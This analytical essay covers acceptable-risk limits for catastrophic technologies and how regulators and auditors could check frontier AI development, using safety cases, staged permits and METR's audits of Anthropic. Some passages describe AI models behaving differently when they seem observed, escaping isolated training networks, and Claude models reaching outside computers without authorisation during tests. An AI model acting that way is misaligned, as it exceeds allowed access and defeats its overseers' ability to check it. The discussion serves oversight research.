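| Moon, first version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 10,000 | 600,000 |
| Moon, revised version, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Moon, revised version, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars, if the Earth's destruction were slow | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
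| Stars, main bound | 1 in 50 million | 120 |

These figures are upper limits. Kent stressed that the true risk could be zero, and is zero if current theory is correct. His companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), lists possible flaws in the bounds but does not challenge the theoretical arguments. He asked only whether the bounds were enough without the theory. His test was whether people would be content to go ahead if they knew the risk equalled the bound. He thought that no government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public, and that risking everyone's life with the same expected number of deaths was at least as bad.

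He then looked for a limit that would be consistent with existing policy. British guidelines for nuclear waste sites told operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to the most exposed people until it fell below one in a million per year. Kent took such an accident to kill about five people. Scaling this up to six billion deaths gives

10^−6 × 5 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 10^−15 per year

Kent argued that the probability of a global catastrophe should be well below about 10^−15 per year. The main star bound, spread over ten years, is about two million times higher. If future generations count as much as people alive now, the limit becomes stricter. Kent supposed that ten billion people could live on Earth at any one time for another billion years, each living for a century. That makes 10^17 lives, about ten million times as many as in his first calculation, and lowers the limit to about 10^−22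 per year.

### The replies to Kent

Álvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN team, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the probability by the world's population. Brookhaven's physicists, by contrast, withdrew the word "comfortable", tightened their calculation by a factor of ten and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. It was reasonable for physicists to leave that question alone, but nobody else took it up. Kent knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to seek fresh authorisation based on the revised report.

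Kent also answered objections he had heard in discussion, including that he had counted the collider's danger but ignored its benefits, since its research might one day lead to a discovery that saved many lives. He accepted that this could justify running some risk, but not calling the risk negligible, as the collider's defenders had done. Richard Posner, an American judge and legal scholar, weighed the benefits and opposed the collider. Johnson reports that Posner doubted that satisfying physicists' curiosity was worth even a slight chance of global catastrophe.

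Some people at CERN and Brookhaven favoured an "asteroid test", under which a man-made risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural one. An asteroid large enough to threaten humanity hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. If one such impact in ten wiped out humanity, the natural risk would be about one in a billion per year. Kent replied that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not excuse itself by pointing to the much larger number of natural deaths.

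The objection that his limit would stop too much useful activity is harder to dismiss. Kent answered that physicists could have lowered the bounds on the risk considerably through more theoretical work and cautious early experiments. That may be true of the collider, but no developer could show that a new technology has a yearly risk below 10^−15, because the chance of a mistake in the argument would be far higher. His procedural proposals are easier to adopt. He wanted society to agree on a limit in advance, and experts with no stake in an experiment to help judge well beforehand whether it met that limit.

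Brookhaven's later decisions show why a risk limit needs to state the period it covers. The safety report assumed ten years of gold collisions. According to Johnson, the laboratory was still running the collider in its fifteenth year without a new safety assessment, although it was now colliding uranium as well as gold, at many times the original rate.

In Kent's reading of Pearl Buck's interview with Arthur Compton, Compton had set a limit on the risk from the Trinity test, and would have stopped if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so this limit would have permitted roughly 7,000 expected deaths. If Buck reported him correctly, one official chose the figure for the whole world.

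### The same arithmetic for AI

Häggström's figure of 8,000 expected deaths, from a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, was for a single AI model. He warns against treating a limit for one model as a limit for the whole technology. If developers may accept a 2% risk of catastrophe for one release, they can presumably accept it again for the next. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* releases, if the risks are independent, is

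*P* = 1 − 0.98^*n*

If each release carries an independent 2% risk, the total risk is 49.7% after 34 releases and 50.7% after 35. To hold the total risk from 35 releases to 2%, the risk from each would have to stay below about 0.06%, or one in 1,700.

The risks may not be independent. If every model were safe or dangerous for the same underlying reason, surviving the first release would be evidence that the others were safe too, and the total risk could stay close to 2%. But newer models are also more capable, so a good record with weak models may be weak evidence about strong ones. A regulator could limit the total by setting a yearly cap for the whole industry and dividing it among projects. It would then have to decide how much each company gets, and a company could no longer defend its project by saying that it adds only a little to the danger.

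### Distrust of tiny probabilities

Multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous loss can lead to strange conclusions. In one example, a stranger promises to save 10^20 people by magic tomorrow if you give him your wallet. Even if you think the chance that he is telling the truth is only one in 10^15, the expected gain is 100,000 lives, so you should apparently hand over the wallet. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging, after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

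Häggström gives the example of crossing a street, which could start a chain of events that ends in a global catastrophe, much as a wrong turn in Sarajevo helped to start the First World War. He puts the probability above 10^−30. Some estimates of how many people could live if humanity settled other galaxies are so large that even a risk this small would mean trillions of expected deaths, but nobody could live by such calculations.

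One remedy is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but then a developer could split a dangerous project into many small ones whose individual risks fall below it. The philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that any theory has at least one of three drawbacks: it sometimes gives up a sure good for a tiny chance of a vast one, it sometimes refuses a vast possible gain to avoid a tiny extra risk, or it allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

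These doubts count against Kent's limit of 10^−22 much more than against the figure of 8,000 deaths. A probability of one in a million is small but not extreme, and American regulators often act on it when a single life is at stake. A legislature that distrusts calculations about distant generations could still calculate the expected deaths among people now alive.

### The case for accepting 2%

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson would accept a much higher risk. In 2023 he proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI. He put his own at 2%, which is 160 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion. According to Häggström, Aaronson's reason is that many other things also threaten humanity, and AI might save us from them.

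Building advanced AI could make people safer if it reduced other risks by more than it added. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of dying out this century without advanced AI, and that AI would halve this danger but add a 2% risk of its own. The total risk would then fall to about 7%.

Waiting can also be the safer choice under the same assumptions. If ten more years of safety research would cut the risk from AI by 1.5 percentage points, to 0.5%, waiting would reduce the total risk, because the other dangers, at 10% a century, would add only about one point over the decade. Aaronson's case therefore depends on how quickly developers can make AI safer, as well as on how dangerous the world is without it.

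His figure applies to AI development as a whole, so a company could not claim a separate 2% for each model. It is also a personal judgement, and others are entitled to a different one. Häggström won't name his own figure, but puts it far below the present risk, which he thinks is in double-digit percentages.

### What AI companies have written down

AI companies publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will manage catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Eight of the twelve companies had described in words, at least in part, what harm they would not accept. None had combined a harm with a probability, so none had stated a complete limit.

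No company documented how it had chosen its tolerance for risk, and almost all scored zero for seeking outside guidance or public input. Google DeepMind scored highest, at 10%, for mentioning relevant research and information shared through industry forums. The researchers scored only the published frameworks, so a company might have consulted a regulator without recording it there. But an undisclosed consultation does little to show that the public agreed to the risk.

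Several companies revised their policies after that scoring. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives their positions as of early June 2026:

| Company | Harm | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | More than 50 deaths from one incident, or $1 billion in damage | "Foreseeable and material" |
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Not stated |
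| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from certain attacks | "Foreseeable and non-trivial" |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a figure | Not stated |
| Meta | Eight catastrophic outcomes, described in words | Not stated |

DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral had published no framework of their own. Anthropic's numbers resemble the definition of catastrophic risk in California, New York and Illinois law, so elected legislators have at least begun to settle how large a harm counts as catastrophic. They have not settled its probability, because one official could read "material" as one in a hundred and another as one in a million. Anthropic's definition also comes from a policy that mainly covers models released to customers, so it is of little use for judging the risks of building one.

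Most companies use capability thresholds, which describe what a model can do, instead of probabilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts nine companies that have them. For example, a company might add safeguards once a model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. Staff can test for this directly, which is a practical advantage. But as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out, such tests do not measure risk. Risk also depends on how many people would try to misuse the model and how well the safeguards would stop them.

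GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, also consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already pose. This makes sense when a dangerous ability is already widely available. But a limit set this way loosens whenever a careless competitor releases a riskier model, and all the companies could gradually come to accept a risk that none of them would have accepted at the start.

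### When estimates differ a thousandfold

A limit is only useful if somebody can tell whether a project meets it. Häggström's double-digit estimate of the risk from AI means at least 10%, which is at least a thousand times the estimate of a sceptic who puts the risk at one in 10,000. Their disagreement would not matter if the limit were one in a million, because both estimates would exceed it. Under Aaronson's limit of 2%, the sceptic would allow the project and Häggström would stop it.

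If a regulator averaged the two estimates with equal weight, the result would be about 5%, half the higher figure, because the lower one hardly affects the sum. Anyone who cares about expected deaths therefore has to take pessimistic estimates seriously, even when they may well be wrong. But always using the highest estimate would let a single alarmist block any project, and letting the developer choose the estimate would make the limit worthless. Before the results are known, the rule has to specify who makes the estimates and how to combine them.

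The Brookhaven report shows why regulators shouldn't rely too much on a single figure. Its revised bounds on the risk, based on the Moon's survival, ranged from one in 50 billion to one in 100,000, a factor of 500,000, depending on what the physicists assumed about strangelets. A developer under pressure could meet almost any limit by choosing convenient assumptions.

Regulators could instead set limits on things that examiners can measure. They could require, for instance, that a model's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon. Stelling and colleagues found no company that had set a measurable target of this kind for its safeguards. Regulators would still have to work out how much harm such a target allows. If 1,000 people a year made an attempt, ten would get through, and if each of them then had a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying out an attack, the yearly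 risk of an attack would be about 1%. Examiners could test the safeguards, but they would have to guess how many people would try and how likely those who got through would be to carry out an attack.

Even so, a stated limit is useful even when estimates are imprecise. Outsiders can see when a company or government weakens it, and can ask why one industry may impose a risk that another may not. A stated limit also separates estimating the chance of a disaster from deciding whether that chance is acceptable, which the Brookhaven physicists at first treated as one task.

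## How a developer would show safety before building

A regulator with a risk limit still has to judge whether an unbuilt project will meet it. American regulators of reactors and medicines make this decision in stages. They let a developer begin on incomplete evidence, then ask for better evidence before allowing anything more dangerous.

### Permission to build a reactor

In November 2026, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow to build four small reactors at its site in Seadrift, Texas. According to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026), the company will need a separate operating licence to fuel or run the reactors.

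The NRC's 2020 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains the two steps. To get a construction permit, a company submits an environmental report and a safety analysis. The safety analysis describes the site and the preliminary design, assesses possible accidents and explains how the plant would prevent them or limit the damage. NRC staff check the design against the regulations and consider earthquakes, the surrounding population, emergency plans and the company's technical competence. A committee of independent experts separately advises the NRC, and a licensing board of one lawyer and two technical members holds a public hearing. The NRC can refuse the permit at the end of this process.

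In November 2026, the NRC announced a rule that would reduce the committee's role by directing it towards new kinds of reactor and other significant safety issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

A company can start building before it has settled every safety question. Under the regulation on construction permits, which FindLaw reproduces, the NRC may approve an incomplete design if the company identifies the safety features that still need research and has a programme "reasonably designed to resolve any safety questions" before construction ends. The NRC must also have reasonable assurance that the plant can run at that site without undue risk to the public. The permit does not approve the safety of any particular feature unless the company requests that approval, so a company that builds around an unproven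 part risks its own money if the research fails.

At this stage the evidence comes from calculations, older reactors and tests of parts. In the Texas reactors, for example, a coating around each particle of fuel is supposed to hold in the radioactive material even at very high temperatures. Engineers can test this by heating coated particles in a furnace long before anyone builds the plant.

To get the operating licence, the company submits the final design and its operating and emergency procedures. By then, inspectors have watched the construction, and the company can test pumps and valves before any fuel arrives. The NRC must find that the final design gives reasonable assurance of public safety. But the Atomic Energy Act (reproduced in Justia's *2020 US Code*, 2020) requires the NRC to license a finished plant that follows the rules unless someone shows good cause not to. Refusals at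 this point are rare. In January 1984, a licensing board refused to license the Byron plant in Illinois because it did not trust the checks on the contractors' work, but it approved the plant later that year after more hearings.

Since 1989, a company has also been able to apply for a single licence covering construction and operation. The application must include a nearly complete design and list the inspections and tests that the finished plant has to pass. This prevents the company from choosing easier tests after it has spent money on the plant.

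### Permission to test and sell a medicine

A chemist can make a new drug compound without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The company needs the FDA's approval only when it wants to give the compound to people.

The company then submits results from laboratory and animal studies, a description of how it makes the drug and a plan for the trial. It must wait 30 days, during which the FDA can block the trial if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk. A separate ethics committee reviews the plan and the consent forms. The first trials usually involve 20 to 100 people and are mainly meant to find a safe dose. Later trials involve several hundred patients and then up to a few thousand, and the FDA can stop them if serious harm appears.

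To sell the drug, the company submits the results of all these trials to the FDA, which can refuse approval if the results do not show that the drug is safe and effective for its intended use, or if the factory cannot make it reliably. The trials can still miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 10,000, a trial in which 3,000 people take it has about a 26% chance of including at least one of these deaths, so companies and the FDA keep watching for harm after sales begin.

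Animal studies can also mislead. In March 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412, at one five-hundredth of the dose that had seemed safe in monkeys. British regulators had approved the trial. All six men suffered multiple organ failure, but survived. The researchers had started the infusions minutes apart. If they had waited to see how the first man reacted, they could have spared the other five.

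*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) suggests the FDA's regime as a model for controlling AI development in stages and the NRC's as a model for requiring features that prevent accidents. However, an AI model can already do harm during training, whereas a reactor cannot melt down before it is fuelled and a drug cannot poison anyone while it is locked in storage. An AI regulator would therefore have less opportunity to step in between stages.

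### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Regulators in several industries ask developers for a safety case, a structured argument like the one the Trinity physicists came close to making. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective the system must meet, the argument that it does so, the evidence for the argument, and the conditions under which the argument holds.

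They sketch one for an AI model that anyone with an online account can use:

- **Objective:** The yearly probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million.
- **Argument:** The model is not capable enough to cause such harm, even if it tries.
- **Evidence:** Experts have named the abilities that would be dangerous, and the developer's staff and outside testers have looked for them.
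- **Conditions:** The case allows for a year of improvements in how people prompt and equip the model, and for a limited amount of extra training. After that, the developer needs a new case.

The argument is the part of a safety case that developers most easily leave out. Suppose a company reports that its model gave wrong answers to 95% of a set of questions about viruses. Someone still has to explain why that model could not help a terrorist, who might need only one good answer. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, although most practitioners think they work. Critics say safety cases can give false assurance because good ones are hard to write and review.

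*Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes making proof of safety a legal duty, whereas a developer could otherwise write a safety case just to organise its own thinking. Regulators would choose the risks and set the limits, and developers would have to show that both development and deployment stayed within those limits. Because the burden of proof would lie with the developer, it could not go ahead if nobody could tell whether a planned model was dangerous.

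The paper's illustrative limits include a one in 100,000 chance of a global threat from AI-assisted biological weapons, the same chance of a widespread loss of control over AI, and a one in 1,000 chance of an unexpected economic shock. The limits don't specify a time period, so legislators could not use them as written. To show that it met them, a developer could provide evidence about how its model behaves, how the model works internally and how the company trained it. The developer would also have to show that it protects its secrets, takes safety seriously and can respond to an emergency.

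Most published work on AI safety cases starts too late for a rule on development. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI researchers have borrowed the method but usually apply it to a finished model awaiting release. Engineers justify an aircraft engine's safety by the decisions they made throughout its design, with tests as only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues want AI developers to start during design too, asking, for example, whether a new model design would make the model's reasoning harder for people to follow, or whether to change the training so that the model learns less about weapons. The criticism is fair, though Buhl and colleagues do say that a safety case could also inform a decision to start training.

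### An example for a planned training run

Suppose a company has trained a model with 10^26 computing operations and wants to train another with ten times as many. It claims that while it trains the new model in a particular data centre, without giving it to anyone else, there is at most a one-in-100,000 chance that the project will cause 1,000 or more deaths. The claim covers only the training, so the company would need another safety case before it used or released the model.

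| Subject | What the company claims | Evidence it can have before training | What should make a reviewer doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted abilities | The model will probably not be able to help with a biological attack or break into well-defended networks | Tests of smaller models, and a forecast with a margin of error | Earlier models did better than the company forecast |
| Security | Thieves are very unlikely to copy the model | Practice break-ins by hired experts, and a list of who can reach the files | The experts reached the files of an existing model |
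| Containment | The model cannot affect outside computers during training | An isolated network, and trials in which existing models try to get out | One of those models got out |
| Stopping | Staff will notice trouble and halt the training | Written conditions, a practice shutdown and a named person in charge | Managers ignored a stopping condition in an earlier project |

The company cannot rely on a model's safeguards to protect the public if the model is stolen. CFG's *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an article from a European think tank, notes that people can remove these safeguards for as little as $200 by training the model further on a few harmful examples. The company therefore has to stop thieves from getting the model's files. The research organisation RAND has defined five levels of security for AI models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT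 for AI* (Belfield, 2024) said that no company had reached the third level, which would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. The two highest levels concern attacks by governments.

The stopping conditions have to be specific enough that two people would agree on whether the model had met them. "Stop if the model seems dangerous" would leave the decision to managers who want to finish. The company could promise to halt training if the model passes a stated score on a weapons test, tries to reach an outside network or improves much faster than forecast. It should also say who may restart training and what they must find out first.

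To reach its overall figure, the company might estimate a 10% chance that the model turns out to be dangerous, a 1% chance that someone then steals it or that it gets out, and a 1% chance that this leads to mass death:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one in 100,000

This calculation works only if the middle figure, the chance of theft or escape, is right for a dangerous model. A model that is unusually good at attacking computers is more likely to escape its network, and thieves would want it more. If the chance of theft or escape rises to 10% for such a model, the total risk becomes one in 10,000, ten times the limit. A reviewer should therefore ask how well the containment would work if the forecast of the model's abilities were wrong.

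### From notification to approval

Belfield proposes introducing government review in steps. At first, companies would only have to tell the government about a planned frontier training run. Later, they would have to submit a risk assessment before training began. It would describe the model's expected abilities and risks, the security arrangements and the testing plans, and outside assessors could comment on it. Eventually, each run might need a regulator's approval, as rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already do.

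In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) recommended registration and reporting duties and raised the possibility of requiring licences for development. They suggested assessing risks before training and avoiding large jumps in ability from one model to the next.

Introducing the duties in this order would let officials read many safety arguments before they had to rule on one, and companies would learn what officials expect. Approval also takes more of developers' time and money than notification. However, a government with only a right to be notified can do little except complain about an alarming plan. Belfield would add stronger duties as models become more dangerous, but officials may recognise that a model is dangerous enough to need them only after a company has built it. Legislators could reduce this problem by deciding beforehand what would trigger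 the stronger duties, such as a model giving real help with a biological weapon in tests.

### Forecasting what a model will be able to do

An assessment before training depends on a forecast, and researchers can make some kinds of forecast well. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used test results from about 7,000 versions of AI models. For each amount of training computation, they estimated a score that only the top 2% of models would beat. They fitted these estimates to older models and checked them against newer ones. On four of six tests, the share of newer models that did not beat the estimated score was within two percentage points of the expected 98%. On difficult mathematics, newer models kept doing better than predicted, because developers had found better ways to train them.

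That is encouraging for a regulator, but the researchers made these comparisons only where the older and newer models had used similar amounts of computation. Although they showed that some forecasts stay accurate as the field changes, they did not show that the same method works for a model much larger than any before it, the case a frontier regulator cares about most.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) used small models to predict the performance of larger ones. The forecasts were useful on the benchmark it examined when at least some of the smaller models had used a hundredth or more of the larger model's computation, and the errors grew when all of them had used less. The company in the example could meet this condition, since its last model used a tenth of the planned computation. But predicting a benchmark score is easier than predicting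 whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that these are hard to predict because smaller models all perform about the same. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it completes the whole task about once in 1,000 attempts:

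0.5^10 ≈ 0.001

If a larger model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the task in 35% of attempts:

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35

Testers who recorded only finished tasks would see almost no success from the smaller model, then a sudden jump with the larger one. If they had measured the separate steps, they might have noticed the danger earlier. This helps only when they know which steps matter, and a model may find a way to do the task that they had not thought of.

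### What testing during training can add

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so they can compare the forecast with the model's actual performance before training ends. The company in the example could test the model after using two, four and eight times the computation used to train its predecessor. If the model was already too good at attacking networks at the first test, the company could stop with 80% of the planned computation unused.

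However, a half-trained model can look less capable than it is, because developers usually teach models to follow instructions and solve problems later in training. Zhang and colleagues found that models without this later training scored far below what similar models could reach with it on mathematics and following instructions. Testers would therefore have to give a copy of the half-trained model some of the later training before testing it. They would have to do this in a secure place, because the copy might be dangerous.

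However many tests a model passes, a fault may remain. Suppose testers choose *n* cases at random from those the model will meet and find no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% gives an approximate upper limit on the failure rate:

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the testers can be fairly confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 cases. At that rate, a service that handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 100,000 times a day. To support a limit of one in ten million, they would need about 30 million tests without a failure. Both estimates assume the tests resemble real use, but an attacker looks for unusual requests that nobody has tested.

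Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, hot gas had damaged seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on flights that landed safely. The physicist Richard Feynman argued that those successes did not guarantee that later flights would be safe, because the seals were not working as designed and nobody fully understood why. *Affirmative safety* applies this argument to AI.

An AI model may also behave differently when it is tested. *Affirmative safety* describes two models that give identical answers in every test, although one always follows its developer's instructions and the other follows them only when it seems to be under observation. More tests of the same sort would not tell them apart, so the paper suggests challenging developers to do so by examining how the models work inside. It reported in 2024 that models could sometimes recognise tests and that research on their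 inner workings was not yet good enough to add much to a safety argument. A developer that relies on good behaviour in tests should therefore explain why the model would behave the same way elsewhere. If the developer cannot explain this, it needs containment that would hold even if the model behaved differently outside tests.

### When the safety argument is wrong

Even a careful safety case may contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how much this matters when the calculated risk is tiny. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report gives the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound, but people want to know the probability overall:

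*P(X)* = *P(X|A)* *P(A)* + *P(X|not A)* *P(not A)*

Suppose the report calculates a risk of one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is wrong, and if it is wrong, the risk of catastrophe is one in a thousand. Then

*P(X)* = (10^−9 × 0.999) + (10^−3 × 10^−3) ≈ 10^−6

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake, so making the original calculation more precise would hardly change the total.

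A one-in-a-thousand chance that a safety argument is wrong is optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Many were too small to overturn a conclusion, so the figure overstates how often an argument fails. But an argument can also fail because its theory is wrong or it omits something important.

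Correcting a mistake could raise or lower the estimated risk, but Ord and colleagues argue that an estimate of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. The size of the correction depends on how dangerous the project would be if the safety argument failed, which is often the hardest figure to estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the idea to CERN's Large Hadron Collider and suggests a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance that its safety assessment was flawed. That chance is a ceiling on the risk, and the real risk could be far lower, because a collider can be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed.

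The same reasoning makes the one-in-ten-million limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch very hard to meet with a single argument. If the argument has a 1% chance of being wrong, and there is a 1% chance of disaster if it is wrong, the risk is at least one in 10,000, even if the developer calculated a lower figure.

A second argument can help a great deal if it does not share the first one's mistakes. Suppose a developer has two independent arguments that the risk of catastrophe is one in a billion, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong. The chance that both are wrong is one in a million. If the risk is one in a thousand when both are wrong, the total risk falls to about two in a billion. A developer could argue that its model will lack dangerous abilities and, separately, that the model could not escape even if it had them. But if the containment argument relies on the model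 being too weak to escape, both arguments depend on the same forecast of the model's abilities and can fail together.

### What a review before building can decide

A reviewer can learn most about things that exist before training starts, such as the data centre's security, the isolated network, the shutdown procedure, the company's earlier models and its record of forecasting what they would do. A company that could not protect its last model, or that badly underestimated it, gives the reviewer good reason to refuse permission to train a stronger one. Nobody can forecast the new model's abilities or behaviour with certainty, so a reviewer cannot certify before training that it will be safe.

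Permission should therefore cover only the training that the reviewer has assessed. It could limit the amount of computation, specify where the training takes place, and list the tests to run during training and the results that would stop it. It could also forbid the company to use the model internally until a further review. The NRC accepts open questions in a construction permit as long as the company can answer them before the reactor runs. An AI regulator would have to set earlier deadlines for some answers. For example, if the safety case depends on an isolated network, the company should show that the isolation works before the model learns to use software tools.

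## How outside auditors check the claims

An isolated network protects the public only if nobody has left a connection open. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests of the models' hacking ability. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

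Anthropic had found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, which record what a model did during a test. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a batch of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering records for METR, a non-profit that tests frontier AI models, so METR helped expose the gap before it had read any of the missing transcripts. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

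### What an auditor needs

Suppose a regulator allows a company to train a model on condition that the network is isolated. An auditor can check this condition if it is stated precisely, for instance as a rule that no computer used in the training can open a connection to an outside address. If the condition were only that the network must be "secure", the company and the auditor might never agree on what that meant.

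The auditor also needs records that the company's staff cannot alter afterwards, such as a log of every attempted connection. It needs access to the data centre as well as to documents, so that it can test for itself whether it can connect to the outside. It must be skilled enough to think of a route that the company overlooked, such as a program for downloading software updates. It must also be able to report that the network failed without losing its income or its access to the company.

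*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors, both commercial and non-profit, use confidential information to verify companies' safety and security claims. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses models internally and how its managers make safety decisions, because a model can cause harm unrelated to its release.

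Each finding would list its assumptions and lapse if any of them stopped being true. For example, if the company gave its model a new software tool during training, the auditor would have to check the network again. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that already assess AI companies, including METR, so they have both experience of audits and a stake in the demand for them.

### Four levels of assurance

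Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What it can conclude | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly information that the company supplies | Whether a particular system appears to have the properties claimed | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum |
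| AAL-2 | More confidential information and fewer of the company's own statements | Whether the company as a whole appears to manage its risks as it claims | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across all the relevant systems and procedures | The same, with more confidence | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deception | That the company has not deceived the auditor about anything important | Not yet feasible |

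In the isolated network example, an AAL-1 auditor might read the network plan, question the engineers and run some agreed tests. At AAL-2, an auditor might also take the connection logs directly from the machines, choose which employees to interview and look for exceptions that managers had approved. The company could still hide a second group of computers. To rule that out, the auditor would need a full account of the company's hardware that did not depend on its honesty.

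Audits at the lower levels are therefore much better at catching honest mistakes than lies. METR's first review of this kind, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), used drafts that Anthropic supplied, and METR acknowledged that its practices at the time would not have withstood a developer that tried to game the review. Such audits may be good enough while companies volunteer for them, but companies will have much more reason to hide things once permission to train a valuable model depends on the result.

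### An audit from start to finish

On November 5, 2026, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Faster research matters for safety because it leaves less time to check each model before the next one arrives.

METR worked by agreement with Anthropic, and no public body appointed it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and employees' use of AI. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review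 that person's work.

The main measurement used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

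Anthropic kept some control over what METR examined and published. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving its models' abilities and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion on that question. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

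METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to disclose that they depended on redacted evidence. It also published a table describing the redacted material, which included estimates of progress in training methods and details of the company's forecasts. But readers cannot tell whether another expert would have interpreted that material the same way. METR wrote that much of it had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached different conclusions.

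### Sound conclusions and weak arguments

METR has also reviewed the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In May 2026, it examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause one by automating research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of employees who used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

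METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests had shown the model's limits and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated a key field. With Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed. An auditor can thus accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. A regulator needs to know whether the auditor also endorsed the argument, because the next safety case may reuse it for a more capable model.

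Anthropic planned to revise the report, so METR wrote a second review covering the expected changes and published both reviews. This let readers see how good the original report was before an outsider helped correct it. But METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep the underlying evidence private.

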